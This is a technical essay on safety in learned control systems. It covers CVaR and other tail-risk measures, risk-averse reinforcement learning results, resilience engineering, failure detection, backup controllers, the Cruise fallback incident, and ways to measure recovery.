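A *chance constraint* limits how often the cost passes a threshold $\ell$:

$$\mathbb{P}(C > \ell) \le \alpha$$

It suits events that either happen or don't, such as a collision. *Value at risk* (VaR) expresses the same idea as an amount. It is the smallest cost that the policy exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

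$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : \mathbb{P}(C > z) \le \alpha\}$$

The chance constraint holds exactly when $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le \ell$. In the example, only 10 per cent of episodes cost more than zero, so the value at risk at 10 per cent is zero, and it would still be zero if the ten bad episodes cost a million each.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages over the whole tail, so it does depend on how bad the bad episodes are:

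$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_t(C)\,dt$$

With 100 recorded episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the mean cost of the ten worst, which is 100 for the example policy. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy *tail-safe* if this number is within the budget. The example policy is not tail-safe, even though its mean cost over all episodes is within the budget.

A limit on the mean restricts the tail somewhat. If costs are never negative, the mean cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes is at most $\mathbb{E}[C]/\alpha$. A mean budget of 25 therefore allows the worst tenth of outcomes to average up to 250. An engineer could guarantee that the worst tenth averages at most 25 by requiring a mean of at most 2.5, but that would also exclude a harmless policy that costs exactly 3 every time.

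### Why theorists prefer CVaR to value at risk

Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the damage. A *risk measure* $\rho$ is the agency's rule for turning a distribution of costs into a deposit. Financial mathematicians call such a rule *coherent* if it satisfies four axioms:

1. Monotonicity: if one robot never costs more than another, whatever happens, its deposit is no larger.
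2. Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of $c$ raises the deposit by exactly $c$.
3. Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
4. Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is at most the sum of their separate deposits, because one robot's good day can offset the other's bad one.

Value at risk violates the fourth. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4 per cent chance of doing 100 units of damage. At the 5 per cent level, each has a value at risk of zero. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84 per cent, so their joint value at risk is 100. An agency that set deposits by value at risk would ask for nothing from two separate owners and 100 from one owner of both. The CVaR is 80 for each robot and 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of their separate CVaRs, 160.

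The same defect can make a robot choose badly. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At the 30 per cent level, their values at risk are 2 and 1.99, so a robot that minimises value at risk picks the second. The CVaR is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second. The mean plus the variance, a popular measure in robotics, fails even monotonicity. It ranks equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as worse than 2, 2, 3 and 4, because the first list is more spread out. In banking regulation, the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk in 2014.

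The mean and the worst case are also coherent, so the axioms do not single out one measure. Majumdar and Pavone add two further axioms and cite a theorem that every measure satisfying all six is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different fractions. They also doubt that subadditivity makes sense for every robot. For example, a humanoid's cost may combine the tilt of its torso with the direction of its gaze, but the robot cannot perform those two tasks separately.

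When decisions are made in sequence, a plan can fail a CVaR limit now even though it is certain to meet that limit later. Suppose the average of the worst half of a delivery robot's outcomes must be at most 20, where higher numbers are worse. A road closure will force the robot onto route A or route B with equal probability. On route A, the outcome will be 30, 10, 0 or 0, all equally likely. On route B, it will always be 20. Once the route is known, the worst-half average is 20 either way, so the plan meets the limit. Before departure, there are eight equally likely outcomes, and the worst four are 30, 20, 20 and 20. Their average is 22.5, so the plan fails. Majumdar and Pavone would avoid such reversals by applying a risk measure at each step to the risk at the next. They concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret than the CVaR of a total.

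### Training a policy to have a better tail

The standard way to impose a budget is a *Lagrangian penalty*. The program gives the policy its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as training goes on:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The multiplier sets a penalty that rises while the policy's mean cost is over budget and falls while it is under. Two policies with the same mean cost produce the same penalty, however different their tails.

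Penalising the tail requires an estimate of it for each action. Reinforcement learning commonly uses a *critic*, a network that predicts the mean total future reward or cost from a given state and action. A *distributional* critic can instead predict a set of quantiles, say 32, learned by *quantile regression*. For the 90 per cent quantile, an underestimate adds nine times as much to the training loss as an overestimate of the same size, so the loss is lowest when the prediction is the cost that 90 per cent of outcomes stay below. Averaging the largest few quantiles gives an approximate CVaR. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses this estimate in the policy's penalty in place of the mean, and raises the multiplier when the worst recent episodes exceed the budget.

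CVaR is awkward to optimise because reinforcement learning works by splitting a total into the next step and the rest. Means split in this way. The CVaR of a whole episode does not, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, explain. Whether a further cost of 5 falls in the worst tenth depends on what the episode has cost already. The usual remedy uses another formula for the same quantity:

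$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \eta,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

In this formula $\eta$ is a threshold. Once it is fixed, the program only has to minimise an ordinary mean, the mean excess over the threshold. For this the policy needs its running total as an input, so the program adds that number to the state. However, the excess becomes known only late in the episode, so the policy gets little feedback before then. Muni and colleagues rework the problem to give the policy a signal at every step, and prove that their algorithms converge.

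Caution can also stop a policy from learning. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long one always costs 4. The budget is 5 and a guard appears 15 per cent of the time, so the short route is within budget on mean cost (4.7) but not on the average of its worst 5 per cent of outcomes (20). An agent trained on mean cost took the short route in all ten training runs. WCSAC, an established risk-averse method, learned the long route in only six. In the other four it got stuck and took neither route, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long one and did not explore it enough. The paper's own method, ORAC, explores using optimistic estimates for uncertain actions, and it found the long route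 every time. With a 10 per cent chance of a guard, the success rates were 30 per cent for WCSAC and 80 per cent for ORAC.

Barrier functions also have a risk-sensitive form, which leaves the policy alone and corrects its actions. The filter described earlier limits how fast the barrier value $b$ may fall under every disturbance in the set. Cosner and colleagues require this only on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k\big] \ge a\, b(x_k), \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

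If $M$ is the largest value of $b$, the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps is then at most $1 - \frac{b(x_0)}{M}a^K$. A generative network learned the differences between predicted and measured motion, and the filter used the network's mean and spread. The filter ran 100 times a second on a quadrotor flying aggressively with a hanging load that the model omitted, and the flight was less cautious than a worst-case bound would allow. The guarantee weakens with time. With $a = 0.999$ and a start at the safest point, the bound is 18 per cent for two seconds of flight and 99.8 per cent for a minute. The guarantee also depends on how well the network has learned the disturbances.

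### Measured tails in navigation and locomotion

Researchers usually report only mean costs on Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, but Tetteh and Fleming measured the tails of the cost distribution. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach a goal or press the right button without touching hazards. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms, all designed to limit mean cost, and ran each finished policy for 100 episodes with a new layout every time. In their results, *return* is the total reward.

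| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-tenth cost | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
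| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

No policy was tail-safe, but eight of the nine rows also exceed the budget on the mean, so the mean alone would have revealed most of these failures. Only CPO on PointGoal1 kept its mean within the budget while its tail was far outside, and it hardly did the task. SAC-Lagrangian was a clearer case in a later test where a robot had to push a box. Its mean cost was 8 and its worst-tenth cost was 76, though it too had almost no return.

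The two researchers then tried to fix the tails with stronger constraints. They made 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1, with four kinds of method:

- In 13 runs, a critic predicted whether the robot could still avoid a violation. Some of these policies ignored reward wherever it predicted that the robot could not.
- In 4 runs, the policy could see how much of its budget was left, and lost reward once it had overspent.
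- In 12 runs, the multiplier followed the tail of the ten most recent episodes instead of the mean.
- In 9 runs, a quantile critic supplied a CVaR penalty for each state and action.

All four failed in the same way. Return fell towards zero as the penalties grew, but the worst-tenth cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, it stayed between 200 and 420. Each run used a single random seed. Only 17 policies, including one trained without constraints, went through the standard test after training.

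Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that any penalty on hazards also discourages the task. They did not isolate the cause. A robot that parked in an open space would also earn no return, but it would presumably incur little cost. The constrained policies did not find even this solution, so their failure may reflect the training methods more than the limits of what is possible on these tasks.

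The result was the opposite in locomotion tasks, where a simulated animal or walker earns reward by running and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. SAC-Lagrangian did badly on the HalfCheetah task, with a mean cost of 308 and a worst-tenth cost of 597. Tetteh and Fleming's controller, OQ-SAC, which they adapted from ORAC, reduced the worst-tenth cost to zero with a return of 2,868. OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed in three of the four locomotion tasks and on four of five seeds in the fourth, but it was never tail-safe on four navigation tasks.

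The new controller was not essential to the locomotion result. OQ-SAC stayed tail-safe on two tasks with either its optimistic exploration or its CVaR penalty removed. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only the mean, also became tail-safe on those tasks when trained with a budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25, though this was tested with one seed.

They attribute the contrast to how often a policy can be both safe and successful in the same episode. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 HalfCheetah test episodes and in 99.5 per cent of those on Walker2d, with a median return above 2,900 in both. A cheetah can run just below the limit and lose little reward. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had good returns, but only 7 per cent of episodes were safe.

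This is a correlation over eight tasks, and every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible. A further experiment tested the explanation within one task, PointGoal1, by varying the number of hazards. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while the worst-tenth cost rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, return fell to 7 and the cost reached 397. The run with two hazards did not fit this pattern, because its return was about zero and its worst-tenth cost was 116, even though it stayed within budget in 94 per cent of episodes. Each setting had only one seed, so these runs cannot establish a trend.

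### A method with better tails

McCarthy and colleagues report much better results on versions of two of the same navigation tasks. They set a cost budget of 10 and measured the average cost in the worst quarter of episodes. On PointGoal1, this was 31.0 for an agent trained on mean cost and 10.0 for ORAC. ORAC also earned less reward, 32.8 compared with 35.1. On PointButton1, ORAC reduced the average from 36.1 to 12.7, which was still over budget. WCSAC's averages on the two tasks were similar to ORAC's, at 10.6 and 11.4, so most of the improvement came from the CVaR penalty that both methods use.

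These results do not contradict Tetteh and Fleming's. Episodes lasted 400 steps instead of 1,000, and the agents trained for five million steps instead of one million. The worst quarter is also an easier test than the worst tenth. An agent that meets the budget of 10 on average over the worst quarter could still average 25 over the worst tenth, two and a half times the budget. ORAC also improved the mean as well as the tail on PointGoal1, where its mean cost was 3.9, a quarter of the other agent's.

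In a third test, the agents kept a building comfortable through random power cuts, which they could prepare for only by charging a battery. The cost limit was 720 per simulated month. In the worst 5 per cent of months, the agent trained on mean cost averaged 861 and ORAC averaged 703. The reward, which measures how little the building strains the grid, was about −606 for the mean-cost agent and −1,299 for ORAC, so ORAC lowered costs in the worst months but strained the grid more.

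Other groups train systems to limit the worst outcomes but report averages. Keswani and colleagues' method had the lowest mean cost on seven of ten benchmark tasks. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) added a CVaR penalty to a robot's training loss, and the robot reached 448 goals in testing instead of 239. Its average violation cost stayed at about 0.05, which doesn't show whether its worst episodes improved.

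### What a CVaR figure depends on

An estimate of CVaR applies only to the conditions in which the episodes were collected. Suppose a delivery robot does 100 units of harm on each snowy day and none on other days. In a city where it snows on 1 per cent of days, its average harm over the worst tenth of days is 10, within a limit of 25. Where it snows on 10 per cent of days, the same robot's average is 100. Defenders of CVaR can reply that it already allows for some change in conditions, because it equals the highest average harm over a range of reweighted probabilities. Engineers can also train for harder conditions. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, predict which simulated conditions will be hardest for the policy and train on those. On a lunar-lander task, the average return in the worst tenth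 of conditions was 266, compared with 186 under ordinary training. They measured return rather than harm, and they still had to choose the range of conditions.

Few episodes fall in the tail, so estimates of it are noisy. In a test of 100 episodes, the 90/10 policy has six or fewer bad episodes about 12 per cent of the time, and the engineer then estimates its CVaR at 60 or less instead of 100. A disaster that happens once in a thousand episodes does not appear in about nine out of ten such tests. The problem gets worse as the tail fraction $\alpha$ shrinks. Keswani and colleagues prove that if a critic's quantiles have a typical error of $\delta$, its CVaR can be wrong by up to $\delta/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so the bound is ten times looser for the worst thousandth than for the worst tenth. Failures as rare as fatal road accidents need other methods, such as very long road tests or specially designed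 simulations.

One reply is to estimate the tail from all the episodes. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use an old inequality that needs only the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost:

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2} \qquad \text{for } \ell > \mu$$

Their method, Canary, was the only one they tested that reliably met its chance constraint during training in all three environments. It is cautious because the inequality it uses must hold for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The 90/10 policy has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the upper bound on the probability of exceeding a threshold of 25 is 80 per cent, while the true probability is 10 per cent. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) instead train several critics and penalise actions on which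 the critics' cost predictions disagree. In 175 runs across five tasks, no rival had both a higher return and a lower CVaR than BCPPO on any task. They state that the penalty is not an estimate of tail probability and gives no safety guarantee.

The choice of fraction is a value judgement, and it can decide whether a policy passes. The 90/10 policy has a CVaR of 100 over its worst tenth but only 20 over its worst half, and it meets the budget of 25 at any fraction of 40 per cent or more. Majumdar and Pavone leave the choice open and suggest learning it from how people weigh risks in the particular application. Robustness requires a similar judgement, since somebody has to decide that the bridge car must withstand gusts of 60 km/h rather than 80. Publishing the CVaR at several fractions at least lets other people apply their own judgement.

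The cost signal may also leave out what matters. In the locomotion tasks only speeding has a cost, so a simulated walker that falls over without exceeding the speed limit incurs none. In McCarthy and colleagues' navigation tasks, pressing the wrong button incurs the same cost as a collision. Hou and colleagues used an artificial cost that jumps when the robot's combined sensor readings pass a fixed size, and they describe it as a stress test, not a physical safety boundary. The limits used to define robustness can leave out a hazard too. But CVaR requires engineers to specify more, because a safety limit only separates acceptable states from unacceptable ones, while an average over bad outcomes also depends on how much worse one is than another. Majumdar and Pavone deal with this by requiring costs to be in money, which makes them comparable but means someone has to put a price on injuries.

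## Resilience: recovering from inputs nobody anticipated

An uncertainty set or a probability distribution can include an event only if someone has thought of it, and nobody thought of the mattress on the bridge. Advocates of resilience argue that the world will keep producing such events, so safety must depend on what a system does after a surprise. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes these events as "model surprise". They are evidence that the model was wrong, not just that something improbable happened, so a better estimate of the tail would not have included them.

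Designing for known hazards can make unknown ones worse. Engineers who minimise cost and weight remove whatever the known hazards do not require. Dietterich (2024) explains in *AI in Open Worlds* that this leaves a design close to the edge of what works, where a small change in conditions can cause a new kind of failure. If wind were the only listed hazard, the bridge car could pass every test with one camera, and the mattress would then blind it. Engineers can fit a second camera, but no listed hazard justifies its cost.

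### Systems that are "poised to adapt"

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how people and organisations cope with surprises, for example in hospitals and space mission control. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, defines resilience in the chapter *RAG* (Resilience Analysis Grid) as a system's ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that it can keep operating. He divides it into the abilities to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. A system may have had no accidents simply because it met no surprises, and Hollnagel argues that accident counts cannot measure resilience because resilience is something a system does.

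Other authors use the word differently. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, sorts the uses into four groups:

- rebound, or returning to normal after a shock;
- robustness, with "resilience" as a mere synonym;
- *graceful extensibility*, the ability to stretch when a surprise exceeds what the system was built for, instead of collapsing;
- sustained adaptability, the ability to go on adapting as conditions change over the years.

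Robustness and resilience can conflict. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make it harder to restore service. Researchers have used teams of agents to test whether training learned controllers for robustness also improves their recovery.

Woods himself uses "resilience" to mean graceful extensibility, and would measure how close a system is to *saturation*, the point at which it has used up its capacity to respond. For example, at a drift of 3.9, the one-number machine from the robustness section needs 88 per cent of its actuator's strength to be sure of staying inside its safe set. It is still within its limits, but has little strength left for a second problem.

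That spare capacity has to exist before the surprise. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, calls such a system "poised to adapt". His example is space shuttle mission control, whose staff practised handling faults but expected the next real one to differ from any they had practised. He considers this kind of improvisation a fundamentally human capability. In his view, a self-driving car is not resilient by itself, but a company that includes the car, its remote staff and its engineers may be. The evidence comes mostly from case studies of organisations, which describe in detail how people coped but do not establish how much the preparation contributed or whether a learned controller could do the same.

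Dietterich has moved towards this position. In his presidential address, he mainly looked for algorithms that could cope with wrong and missing models. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) has the motto "Design is never finished". Engineers choose sensors, training data and safety margins while designing a product. Dietterich wants them to keep the rejected options and the design tools available so that they can resume the work when a new hazard appears. He observes that only humans currently detect and compensate for such hazards, but suggests that AI could help to spot anomalies, diagnose them and propose repairs.

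### Noticing that something is wrong

An *anomaly detector* gives each input a score for how unusual it is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers call the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data *out-of-distribution detection*. Many methods measure the distance from a new input to the nearest training examples, using the features inside the neural network instead of raw pixels.

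Detecting unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. In one experiment that Dietterich reports, a network learned 80 classes of image and was then shown images from 20 new ones. Two standard distance methods did no better than guessing at telling new from known. A simpler score, based on how strongly the network favours its top answer, ranked a new image as stranger than a known one 72 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In other tests the figure ranged from 73 to 91 per cent. Dietterich attributes the errors to the network responding to missing familiar features rather than to strange ones. It would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, and it may raise a false alarm over an ordinary elephant partly hidden by a tree. Larger models trained on more varied data have since improved detection a great deal, though it is still imperfect.

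A strange input is also not the same as a coming failure, because a policy may handle it well. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore combine two signals. One measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. For the other, the policy generates many possible action sequences for the same observation, and the program measures how scattered they are. They tested the method on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, and deliberately altered some of the scenes. The results depended heavily on the alarm rule:

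| Alarm sounds when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both signals are high | Varies during the run | 91% | 35% |
| Either signal is high | Constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either signal is high | Varies during the run | 100% | 95% |

The rule that caught every failure also flagged nearly every success. False alarms matter more as failures become rarer. If a robot fails in 10 runs out of 1,000, the rule in the second row catches about 9 of those failures and flags about 347 of the 990 successes, so one alarm in 39 is real. Ordinary use would probably produce fewer false alarms than these tests, since many test scenes were deliberately unusual. Even so, an operator who sees dozens of false alarms for each real one may start to ignore all of the alarms.

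Engineers can limit false alarms with *conformal prediction*, which sets the threshold from past runs. Suppose they record 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest score any of them reached. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is one in 20. The method needs no examples of failure, but it doesn't guarantee that failures will be caught (*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, 2026). In the table, the false-alarm guarantee covers only the constant thresholds.

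The guarantee depends on the next run resembling the earlier ones, which is hard to maintain. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operators' behaviour among the causes that weaken the guarantee in service, and recommends recalibrating over time. *SAFECAST* (2026) found that training and calibrating detectors on deliberately altered cases can make them more robust when conditions shift.

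### Handing over to a backup controller

An alarm helps only if the system has something safer to do. The system can slow down, stop, ask a person for help or hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have already verified. Lui Sha described the last option, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

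With a learned controller, a takeover works as follows:

1. The learned controller runs the machine while the backup runs alongside it, preferably with its own sensors.
2. At each step, a switch checks whether the backup could still recover the machine if the learned controller did its worst until the next check.
3. If the answer is no, if the anomaly detector raises an alarm or if the learned controller's command arrives late, the switch sends the backup's command to the motors.
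4. The learned controller gets control back only after the machine has spent some time well inside the region the backup can handle. Otherwise the two might keep alternating.

A safety filter corrects individual actions, whereas a backup can drive the machine when the learned controller has stopped producing actions at all.

The delay before the takeover matters a great deal. In the one-number machine with disturbances of up to 0.2, a backup can keep the drift within 4. Suppose the learned controller breaks and pushes outward at full strength, while the disturbance pushes the same way. Each step then turns a drift of $x$ into

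$$1.2x + 1 + 0.2$$

If the backup takes over after one bad step, it can guarantee recovery only if the machine started within 2.33 of the centre. After two bad steps, that limit shrinks to 0.94. After three, the backup can't guarantee recovery even if the machine started exactly in the centre, because the machine drifts to 1.2, then 2.64, then 4.37. Averaging a detector's scores over several steps reduces false alarms, but it can use up the time the backup needs.

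### When the fallback does the harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started the fallback for that case, pulling over. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at roughly 7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November the company recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to collisions.

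Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way, and the event that triggers a fallback may make an assumption like that false. If the taxi had stayed where it was after hitting her, it would not have dragged her.

Staying put can also cause problems. Stalled robotaxis blocked junctions during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025. The right fallback therefore depends on what has gone wrong, which the system has to diagnose when its information is least reliable. After a collision, it makes sense to choose the fallback that relies on the fewest assumptions, and to let the car move again only once it has positive evidence that the space around and beneath it is clear.

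### Adapting the controller

A fallback may bring a machine to a safe halt, but a robot with a broken leg may still have to get home. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a six-legged robot that could recover its ability to walk after damage. Before the robot walked, a program searched in simulation for thousands of gaits and recorded how fast each one was. The researchers then damaged the robot in five ways, including breaking and removing legs. The robot tried a promising gait, measured its speed, revised its predictions for similar gaits and tried again. In less than two minutes, it found a gait that worked, without diagnosing what had broken.

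This is good evidence for resilience because nobody had to list the kinds of damage in advance. But the gaits came from a simulation of the undamaged robot, so the method works only if it finds one that also suits the damaged body. The robot could also make bad attempts without serious harm, whereas a car at 100 km/h covers more than three kilometres in two minutes and cannot safely experiment with its steering during that time.

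Adaptation can be more limited than this. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) keeps a conventional controller and lets a learned agent adjust its settings at every step. In the simpler version, the controller reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and the agent adjusts the weight on each. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, which limits how far wrong the agent can go. This matters because the tests included cyberattacks that feed the system false data, and a controller that adapts to false data can adapt in the wrong direction. The agents' resilience depended on the reward they were given, and the best results came from rewarding a steady decrease in a combination of current and accumulated error. No single design was the most resilient, was the most accurate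 and needed the least computation.

### Learning from near misses

Onboard adaptation deals with the current surprise, but people have to find out what happened and change the design to prevent the next one. Dietterich proposes that operators track the number of anomalies and near misses, because these can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. A *near miss* with a known hazard is easy to define. It occurs when the system enters the safety margin around the hazard, such as when a car comes closer to a cyclist than the engineers intended.

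Other near misses do not appear in a car's log. Suppose a car must stay two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear. The car records a separation of more than two metres, so the log shows no violation. Dietterich calls this a *counterfactual near miss* because the car would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had not moved. To detect such cases, a program would need a causal model of what the pedestrian would otherwise have done. In 2025 he described the problem as unstudied.

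Some repairs are simple, such as collecting images of a new kind of vehicle and retraining the vision system. But if the car failed because a new kind of obstruction hid a pedestrian, it may need another sensor. One repair is also not always enough, as Waymo's recurring failures in construction zones show.

### Measuring a recovery

Engineers describe a recovery by plotting performance over time. Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, define the usual measures for communication networks, and the same formulas apply to a robot. Let $Q_t$ be performance at time $t$ and $Q_{\max}$ its normal level. If performance starts to fall at $t_f$ and settles again at $t_r$, the *depth of loss* and the *area under the loss curve* are

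$$M = \max_t\,(Q_{\max} - Q_t), \qquad L = \sum_{t=t_f}^{t_r}\left(1 - \frac{Q_t}{Q_{\max}}\right)$$

The *time to detect* runs from the start of the fall to the alarm, and the *time to recover* runs from the alarm to $t_r$. The *residual deficit* is any shortfall that remains after $t_r$.

Suppose two controllers each run a robot arm that normally sorts ten parcels a minute. In minute 1 the suction cup tears, and both controllers detect the problem in minute 2. Their output, as a percentage of normal, is:

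| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 100 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Controller B | 100 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

Both lose 60 points at worst, so a test that records only the depth of loss rates them equal. A recovers two minutes after detection and B takes six. The areas are

$$L_A = 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5, \qquad L_B = 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.7$$

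A loses 15 parcels and B loses 27. If A settled at 95 per cent instead of 100, its area would barely change, because the sum stops once performance settles. But over the rest of an eight-hour shift, the remaining deficit would amount to about 238 parcels.

Farooq and Zhu also allow each moment's loss to have its own weight. If people stand beside the arm in minutes 1 and 2, and losses in those minutes count ten times as much, the totals become 12.3 for A and 13.5 for B, and the faster recovery hardly matters. Choosing the weights is a value judgement, like choosing the tail fraction in CVaR.

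Counting parcels measures output rather than safety. An arm that stopped completely when the cup tore would score worst on all of these measures, even though it might have been the safest. For a safety claim, $Q_t$ has to be something like the remaining braking power or the distance from people.

A formula can also measure something other than its name suggests. Garcés and colleagues define *adaptive capacity* as one minus the ratio of squared error after an attack to squared error before it, limited to values between 0 and 1. A controller that returns exactly to its earlier accuracy scores zero, the same as one that never recovers. Only a controller that becomes more accurate than it was before the attack scores above zero.

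### What recovery cost household agents

Two systems can also finish the same task with very different amounts of trouble. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten AI agents, most of them planning with language models, on 400 simulated household tasks such as finding and moving objects. The researchers disturbed the physical surroundings, the state of objects and the wording of instructions, and raised the severity in steps. They used three families of measures:

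- *Rebound* is the extra work an agent needs to get back on track, expressed as a *recovery cost*.
- *Stability* is how much a small change in the instructions or conditions disrupts the agent's progress.
- *Graceful extensibility* is how performance declines as stress rises. Its main number is the highest severity, from 0 to 1, at which the agent still meets minimum standards.

The recovery cost is

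$$C_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r} \frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^*_t}\, g_t$$

where $t_d$ is the step at which the agent leaves its normal course and $t_r$ the step at which it returns. $W$ is the work that would normally remain at $t_d$, $\Delta\tau_t$ is how long a step takes, $\tau^*_t$ is how long it usually takes, and $g_t$ is the excess effort. That effort includes extra planning, extra movement and retries, and a penalty for lost progress and added risk.

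Among episodes that ended in success, physical disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. Success rates do not measure this increase. The agents Reflexion and CoPAL completed 56.3 and 55.8 per cent of their tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 57.3 and CoPAL's was 11.9. A low recovery cost is not enough either, since ReAct had the lowest, 6.5, but succeeded in only 38.5 per cent of tasks.

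No agent was best on all three families. Modifying an agent to improve its results on one often made its results on another worse. A change aimed at rebound reduced recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but it also reduced the share of work the agent completed from 89 to 82 per cent. A change aimed at graceful extensibility raised completion from 83 to 92 per cent but nearly tripled the recovery cost.

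The study shows that outcome scores miss real differences in how agents recover. It is weaker evidence about safety, since recovery cost mainly measures effort. An agent can recover with little effort by doing something dangerous, although the formula's risk term should account for some of this. A language model supplied part of the scoring. The researchers designed every disturbance themselves and have not yet checked whether the profiles hold on physical robots.

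### Testing for surprises

Whoever designs a resilience test has anticipated the events in it, so no test can give the probability that a system will survive every possible surprise. But an event is unanticipated relative to a particular design, and the tester can know things that the designer did not. A test can therefore show whether a system copes with specific events that its designer did not anticipate.

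A test team can therefore hold back whole types of disturbance. The designers train the robot on wind and slippery floors, and the testers jam a wheel without warning. If the robot recovers from 20 types drawn at random from a large pool, the designers can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on less than 14 per cent of the pool. The figure applies only to the pool, because nobody can draw at random from every disturbance that could occur.

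Computer search can find test cases that people would not think to write down. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a program that alters the movements of other vehicles in recorded traffic to make a self-driving system fail. It raised the number of collisions by 376 per cent, and retraining on the cases it found prevented some of them. But a search that changes only vehicle movements cannot find failures caused by other things, such as a mattress in the road.

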